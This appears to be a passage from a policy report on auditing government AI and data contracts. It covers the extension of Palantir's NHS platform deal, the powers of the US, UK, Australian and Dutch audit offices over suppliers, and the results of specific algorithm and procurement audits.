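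Mosley has a point about the source of the opposition, but reputation affects performance when patients can withhold their data. Frith wrote in August that, over four months, about 60,000 more people had opted out of sharing their records for research and planning, and that he was worried about mistrust of Palantir. That is only 0.1 percent of England's population. In 2021, an unpopular scheme to collect GP records pushed the opt-out rate from below 1 percent to above 5 percent, which is more than two million people. Mistrust of Palantir would endanger research if it caused opt-outs on that scale, which hasn't happened.

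The agreement's terms on reputation are broader for subcontractors than for Palantir. NHS England can have a subcontractor removed for conduct that damages public trust in the health service, even if the conduct is unrelated to the contract. Palantir's own promise not to bring the NHS into disrepute covers only acts "in relation to this Agreement", which excludes its founders' politics and its military work.

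The government's review reportedly concluded that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive. Tom Hegarty of Foxglove, which campaigns on technology and rights, called the claim "frankly, nonsense" in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), because the contract obliges Palantir to provide bridging support for up to 24 months after it ends. Foxglove is right that hospitals would not have lost the platform immediately, but the review was also right that no replacement was ready, and bridging support only keeps the old system running.

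Bridging from February 2027 could have lasted until February 2029, almost exactly as long as the extension. Palantir would then have been a departing supplier with a duty to help its successor, whereas under the extension it remains the main supplier while more trusts join. In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, Hegarty (2026) complains that ministers could have told Palantir its contract was over but instead continued it for two years.

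Frith announced the decision to the Commons and called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". According to *UK to end Palantir's NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026), the formal tender will begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. It will favour open standards and leave more room for British technology, though foreign firms may bid. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS".

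### What leaving in 2029 would take

The 2027 exit failed because the time to start a new competition passed before most MPs were paying attention. The last competition took about 14 months, from the first notice in January 2023 to the start of the contract in March 2024, and the winner didn't have to move hospitals off a rival's software. Another competition of that length would have had to start by mid-December 2025 to finish by 15 February 2027. A few weeks later, the government was telling Parliament that its guidance reinforced the platform's role. By the time the committees intervened in June and July 2026, NHS England could only have left by using the bridging period.

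The new timetable has a similar weakness. A tender that starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months would end in January 2029, leaving about two months to move every hospital before the contract is due to end in March. If the tender started in December 2027, it would end in June 2029, after that date. To keep the option of a further year, NHS England must give notice by the end of December 2028, before even the earlier tender would have produced a winner. Ministers have promised that the contract will end in March 2029, but it still contains both one-year extension options, which would allow Palantir to stay until March 2031, the last date in the original contract.

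Starting the tender in early 2027 would help more than any new clause. NHS England could also pay a second supplier to rebuild a few of the most used tools and run them alongside Foundry in two or three hospitals. Officials would then know how long a move takes and which functions are hard to copy. The programme already has a "Solution Exchange" where other suppliers offer applications, but these are made for the FDP, so they don't show that anyone can replace Foundry.

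Moving the data itself should be comparatively easy, because the hospitals still hold the original records and Palantir must hand over copies. It is harder to move the links from each hospital's systems to the common structure, the rules on who may see what, and the logic inside each tool. A trial export would show how much of this comes out in a form another supplier can use. If NHS England runs the trial in 2027, it can put whatever is missing into the tender.

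NHS England's staff would be a relative strength in a change of supplier. NHS England says that they operate and maintain the core services and have developed many of the national products. They know the hospitals' data, which a new supplier would not, but the skills they use daily are in Foundry, and the contract's training academy is a partnership with Palantir. They would need time to learn a new system while keeping the old one running.

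If the tender scores rivals on a price that includes the cost of moving hospitals to their platforms, Palantir starts with an advantage it gained partly from contracts it won without competition. NHS England could pay for the move from a separate budget and compare bids on the cost of running the service. It could also stop pressing trusts that don't use Palantir's platform to adopt it before 2029, since each new user adds to the work of switching supplier.

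## What public audit offices can see and change

The terms of Deloitte's welfare review in Australia limited what the firm could examine. A public audit office has more freedom because it works for parliament, chooses most of its subjects itself or takes them from legislators, and can demand records by law. Two US senators, one from each party, asked for the latest American audit of how federal agencies buy AI.

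The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits for the US Congress, the National Audit Office (NAO) for the British Parliament and the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) for the Australian Parliament. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) audits the Dutch central government and is separate from the city office that examined Rotterdam's fraud model. All four can read nearly everything a government department holds, but their powers over the department's suppliers differ much more.

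### What each office may demand from a supplier

| Office | Main legal basis | The firm that signed the contract | Firms further down the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 41 U.S.C. 4706 (civilian) and 10 U.S.C. 3841 (defence) | Records that directly pertain to the contract, and interviews with current staff | Subcontractors, but generally not those selling commercial products |
| NAO | National Audit Act 1983, a 2003 order on access, and contract clauses | Documents needed to audit accounts; for other studies, whatever the contract allows | Subcontractors, with the same division |
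| ANAO | Auditor-General Act 1997, sections 18B, 32 and 33 | Documents, information and answers on written notice | The same notice can go to any person |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | Government Accounts Act 2016 | Mainly bodies with public tasks, subsidies, loans or guarantees | Little for an ordinary software seller |

The US audit right covers negotiated contracts above the limit for simplified purchases, which excludes most of the cheap tools that agencies get without review. Federal purchasing rules write this right into contracts through clause 52.215-2 for most negotiated contracts and part of clause 52.212-5 for commercial products. Agencies are now replacing those rules with rewritten text, but the right comes from statutes.

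In the earlier example of a $2 million assistant that a model update made less accurate, GAO could read the small firm's invoices, monthly accuracy checks and emails about the update, and question its engineers. It could not make the firm produce a record it doesn't normally keep. GAO probably could not examine the company that trained the model, because the codified rules exempt commercial subcontractors that do not have to certify their costs.

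Even a developer that signs with the government directly might be able to withhold much from auditors. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), GAO sought a drug company's cost records for medicines sold to the government at fixed prices. The Supreme Court let GAO see records of the direct costs of making them, but not of research and marketing costs that the company had not allocated to those contracts. A language model trained for the whole market resembles such a drug, since the developer did most of the work before the agency signed and for all its customers.

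GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) notes that defence agreements made outside the main procurement rules don't always include the usual oversight clauses, so officials have to decide which protections to add. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements of this kind with four leading AI companies. For prototype projects above $5 million, 10 U.S.C. 4022 generally requires a clause giving GAO access to the records of every participant, including the AI developer, though some firms that have not recently accepted government audits are exempt.

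When Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) studies whether a department spent money well, the National Audit Act 1983 gives it access only to documents that the department holds or controls. A 2003 order extends access to contractors and subcontractors, but only for auditing accounts. Departments therefore usually include a standard contract clause that gives the head of the NAO access to a supplier's documents. An official who accepts a vendor's click-through terms for a tool gets no such clause, so a later study of that tool would depend on what the vendor had given the department.

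Australia's law is the broadest. The Auditor-General can direct any person in writing to hand over documents or answer questions, and refusing is an offence. The office can also audit a "Commonwealth partner", which includes firms that indirectly supply services for a federal purpose. In principle this covers a model developer several contracts away from the agency, though a foreign company without an Australian office would be hard to compel.

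### How the Dutch auditors tested nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (January 2021) presented an audit framework before the court had chosen what to test. The framework covers five aspects: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT management, and ethics. The first three contain 47 risks, each paired with a question. One risk is that outside experts leave after building an algorithm and take their knowledge with them, and the matching question is whether the organisation has recorded its agreements with outside parties. Ethics has no questions of its own because the auditors tied its principles to questions in the other four aspects.

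The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) tested a selection of government algorithms. The auditors started from their 2021 inventory and added systems they found through press reports, the National Ombudsman, the research institute TNO and colleagues who audit ministries. They chose algorithms that strongly affect people or businesses and those they thought most likely to go wrong, while seeking a range of policy areas and a mix of simple and complex technology. Because they deliberately picked risky systems, the results cannot be generalized to the whole government.

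The audit covered only systems in use, which ruled out two early candidates. One was a model that the benefits office had used until July 2020 to pick claims for manual checks. The Dutch privacy regulator had judged the model's use of nationality discriminatory. The auditors pointed out that without the model, the office needed more people to check claims.

For each risk, the organisation had to explain how it limited that risk and supply documents as evidence. The auditors also held interviews. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They sent their ratings to the organisation, considered its reply and any new documents, and rated the safeguards again. Finally, the whole team compared the nine cases for consistency.

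The auditors then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. If a safeguard was ineffective, they rated the risk high unless the context or some other measure reduced it. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on at least one of the important elements.

| User | Task | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving-licence office | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Passed | |
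| Fines collection agency | Matches number plates to addresses | Passed | |
| Inlichtingenbureau, a data-exchange body | Sends councils alerts about welfare recipients | Passed | |
| Enterprise agency | Scores claims for Covid business support | Failed | Control of access and changes |
| Benefits office | Assesses housing benefit claims | Failed | Control of access and changes |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension claims | Failed | Control of access and changes |
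| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed | No bias check or privacy assessment |
| Migration department | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | Outsourced without clear agreements |
| Identity data office | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed | Outsourced and opaque to the agency |

All three systems that passed were technically simple. Both organisations that had outsourced the development and management of their algorithm failed, but relying on an outside organisation did not by itself make a system fail. The fines agency relies on address data from the vehicle registry, and it passed partly because it had written down the service it expected and regularly checked that the registry was providing it.

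The identity data office had no clear agreement with its supplier about the algorithm. It could not check whether the software still did its job, and it did not know which features of a photo affected the result. The auditors couldn't find out either, although at other organisations they had seen the models and could explain in outline how they worked. The national auditor therefore knew no more about this system than the agency had a right to know under its contract. If the software rejected photos of some nationalities more often, nobody in government would have known. Running a few thousand varied photos through the software might have shown whether it did, without access to its code.

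A pass meant that an organisation had taken measures against the main risks. The auditors did not measure how often the systems made wrong decisions, as the state did in Michigan, or how much more often they selected one group than another, as the journalists did in Rotterdam. But the auditors' questions are broad enough to catch some bad rules. One is whether the law allows an automated decision, and Michigan's night-time fraud findings would probably have failed that test.

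### What followed in the Netherlands

The state secretary for digitalisation replied to the draft on 11 May 2022. She asked each department's chief information officer and privacy or data-protection officer whether it was responsible to keep using the six failed algorithms until the faults were repaired. Their answers reassured her that the algorithms were safe enough to use for the time being. These officials worked in the same departments, but they at least had to put their judgement on record.

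Several of the organisations rejected some or all of the findings. The Algemene Rekenkamer called the replies from the police and the migration department worrying and suggested that the responsible minister ask them to deal with the risks. It also had to repeat two of its four recommendations, on agreements with suppliers and on IT controls, from its report 16 months earlier.

In October 2024 the Court published its first count of AI in central government. It found 433 systems at 70 organisations, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. The organisations had built most of them in-house, but the Court warned that many ordinary IT systems now contain AI, so a body may buy it without knowing. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that the infrastructure ministry and the justice and asylum ministries had 84 each, together 39 percent of the total.

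The organisations had classified most of these systems as "minimal risk" themselves. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) quotes the Court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, as warning that "there's an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk". A low rating spares the organisation the stricter duties of the EU's AI Act. The nine algorithms of 2022 would make up about 2 percent of the 433, and some of the nine are simple decision trees that might not count as AI.

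The Court has since checked individual algorithms in its yearly audits of ministries, including algorithms used by Customs and the police in the audits for 2025. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026), published in May, recommends improvements to the algorithm that Customs uses in its export checks and rates the export-control policy as only moderate. The audit of the justice ministry, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026), has a section on iTrechter, a police algorithm. By 9 June the Court had answered questions about the new audits from Parliament's digital affairs committee, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026).

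In February 2026 government inspectors, not the Court, reported that the Dutch probation service's risk assessments were wrong 20 percent of the time, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). The service uses its algorithm in about 44,000 cases a year, and judges use the reports based on it when they decide on sentences and early release. If the error rate applied to every case, about 8,800 assessments a year would be wrong.

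### What GAO learned from 13 purchases

GAO's April 2026 study has the most detail on contracts. GAO staff examined 13 AI purchases at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials in charge. The sample isn't representative, but it shows how ordinary contract gaps affected the systems these agencies bought.

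Maven, a military programme that analyses images to identify potential targets, began without well-defined requirements because the Pentagon wanted the technology quickly. Officials then found that they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliverables, so they are adding performance requirements to later contracts. The disaster agency FEMA bought a tool that assesses storm damage from aerial images but did not obtain certain data rights, so it could not share the results with state partners. To meet a deadline, FEMA used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps draft disaster plans, but that contract did not let it require testing after the award.

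Army officials rejected a proposal for targeting software that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. They are looking for a cheaper licence.

Officials at all four agencies, and at the Commerce Department, described the same six difficulties: access to experts, data rights, slow purchasing procedures, vague requirements, testing and cost. They also said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. GAO therefore asked whether agencies write down what they learn, and found that none of the four required it.

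The veterans' department dropped a tool that searched survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts because the improvement did not justify the cost. Nobody recorded the lessons, although the department was buying other AI for suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that the damage model confused different types of dwelling but did not document the problem, and the agency kept the vendor for another 12 months.

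GAO recommended that each of the four agencies collect such lessons and send them to a shared repository that GSA runs. All four agreed, and Homeland Security promised to update its guidance by July 2026. The remedy is modest compared with the problems GAO describes. A database of lessons can't give FEMA rights it failed to buy, though it could give the next official who buys damage-assessment software a reason to ask for them.

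Progress since earlier GAO work has been slow. In June 2023 GAO called for department-wide guidance on buying AI at the Pentagon. The Pentagon had told its staff in June 2022 to write a toolkit of standard contract wording, and it was still developing the toolkit in September 2025. Meanwhile, federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, by the government's own count.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in May that the Small Business Administration had not consistently published information on its uses of AI, including how it had bought the systems. An auditor who wants to select risky systems to audit, as the Dutch did, first needs a reliable list of the systems in use.

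### The Australian tax office and the British survey

In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) published its audit of AI at the Australian Taxation Office, which had 43 AI models in production, according to IDM's trade-press article *ATO's AI Governance Falls Short, Audit Reveals*. The auditors rated the tax office's arrangements "partly effective", the second-lowest of the ANAO's four usual ratings. Austaxpolicy's *Auditor General Report Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* lists three areas behind that rating: governance, the design and deployment of models, and monitoring and reporting.

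The rating covers the management of all 43 models, so readers cannot tell from it whether any one model treats taxpayers wrongly. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) describes its focus on governance as a first step in auditing new technology. It made seven recommendations, and the Australian Taxation Office accepted all of them in full (*ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI*, 2025). The ANAO has also listed the tax office's data governance as a possible subject to examine next.

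The British figures are older. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reported that 37 percent of the public bodies that answered its survey had deployed AI, in 74 uses. The office's announcement, *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*, adds that 70 percent were testing or planning it. These figures are a baseline from before tools such as the NHS platform's AI features had spread widely, and they measure the use of AI, not the quality of contracts.

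The National Audit Office (NAO) has since turned to guidance, publishing its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* in May 2026 for audit and risk committees, which oversee controls inside each public organisation. The guide could reach far more systems than the NAO's own staff could examine, but its effect depends on committees that belong to the organisations they supervise.

The National Audit Office went further in August with *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026), which describes informing trust in public-sector AI as central to the office's future role and commits the office to challenging poor value for money. Its *Cross-government* page lists a study called "Procurement innovation in government" as due in spring 2027. If the study appears on time and covers large data contracts, NHS England could use it before opening the tender to replace Palantir in the second half of that year.

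### Late reports and small samples

Audits usually describe a system after the most important decisions about it have been made. GAO worked on its study for 18 months, and the oldest contract in it dates from 2018. The veterans' suicide-prevention tool had been out of service for more than three years when the report came out, and FEMA had retired both of its tools by February 2026. Michigan's auditor general counted the backlog of appeals after MiDAS had accused thousands of people. An audit does little for the people subject to these systems unless it leads to refunds or keeps the next purchase from repeating the same problems.

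Audit samples are small because of limited money and staff as much as method, and audit offices could partly overcome this by checking decisions instead of models. The department holds the case files, and an auditor's legal access is strongest there, so no supplier can refuse, however many firms stand between the agency and the developer. For example, auditors could draw 200 random decisions from each of the nine Dutch systems and compare them with the facts and the law.

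9 × 200 = 1,800 files

1,800 × 30 minutes = 900 hours

That is a little over half of one full-time post for a year. If 5 percent of a system's decisions were wrong, the sample of 200 would normally contain between 4 and 16 errors, which is enough to distinguish a sound system from one like MiDAS. The sample would be too small to compare minorities or find rare faults, and some decisions, such as a prediction of crime in a district, have no file that shows whether they were right. The four offices' recent work on AI has mostly examined governance, contracts and safeguards rather than samples of decisions.

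### Whether anyone has to listen

None of the four offices can order a department to switch off an algorithm or a vendor to repair one. They publish their findings and depend on ministers and parliaments to act. A discouraging example from outside AI is the Dutch criminal justice system, on whose problems the Algemene Rekenkamer has published 39 reports since 2012. In 2026 it raised its verdict on the justice minister's coordination to a "serious" shortcoming because criminal cases still take too long. Parliament had made progress on this a condition for approving the minister's conduct in 2024, and he met only some of its conditions.

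In a better example from the same audit, the Court had reported the previous year that some final criminal convictions were registered under a different name from the one the judge intended. The minister acted quickly, and the Court stopped rating the problem as serious, though other agencies still have to help correct the errors. That fault was specific, and it was clear who was responsible for it. Recommendations about AI are often vaguer, so a department can claim to have improved its governance long before anyone can show that its decisions are better.

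Accepting a recommendation therefore means little unless the agency acts on it. The American agencies and the Australian tax office accepted every recommendation, but this did not require them to act immediately. GAO has for years reported that agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years, a good record for a body that can't compel anybody. But four years is a long time for AI, and a contract signed when the auditors reported could be over before the agency acts. The Dutch Court also keeps a public record of finished and open recommendations, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verslag van werkzaamheden 2025*, so members of parliament can ask about a particular one.

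Audit offices also need the specialists that departments lack. The NAO brought in an outside academic, Professor Alan W. Brown, to co-author its 2024 report, according to the University of Exeter's *Government's approach to realising benefits of AI assessed in new report*. An academic is a fairly safe choice, though one who advises AI suppliers would have interests to declare. A large consultancy would be riskier, because it might be reviewing a system that it or a client had built. The ANAO already uses private accounting firms for part of its work on financial statements, and the largest of them also sell advice and technology to federal departments. If it hired those firms to test AI, it would have to check every one for conflicts of interest before each audit, and could be left with few qualified firms to choose from.
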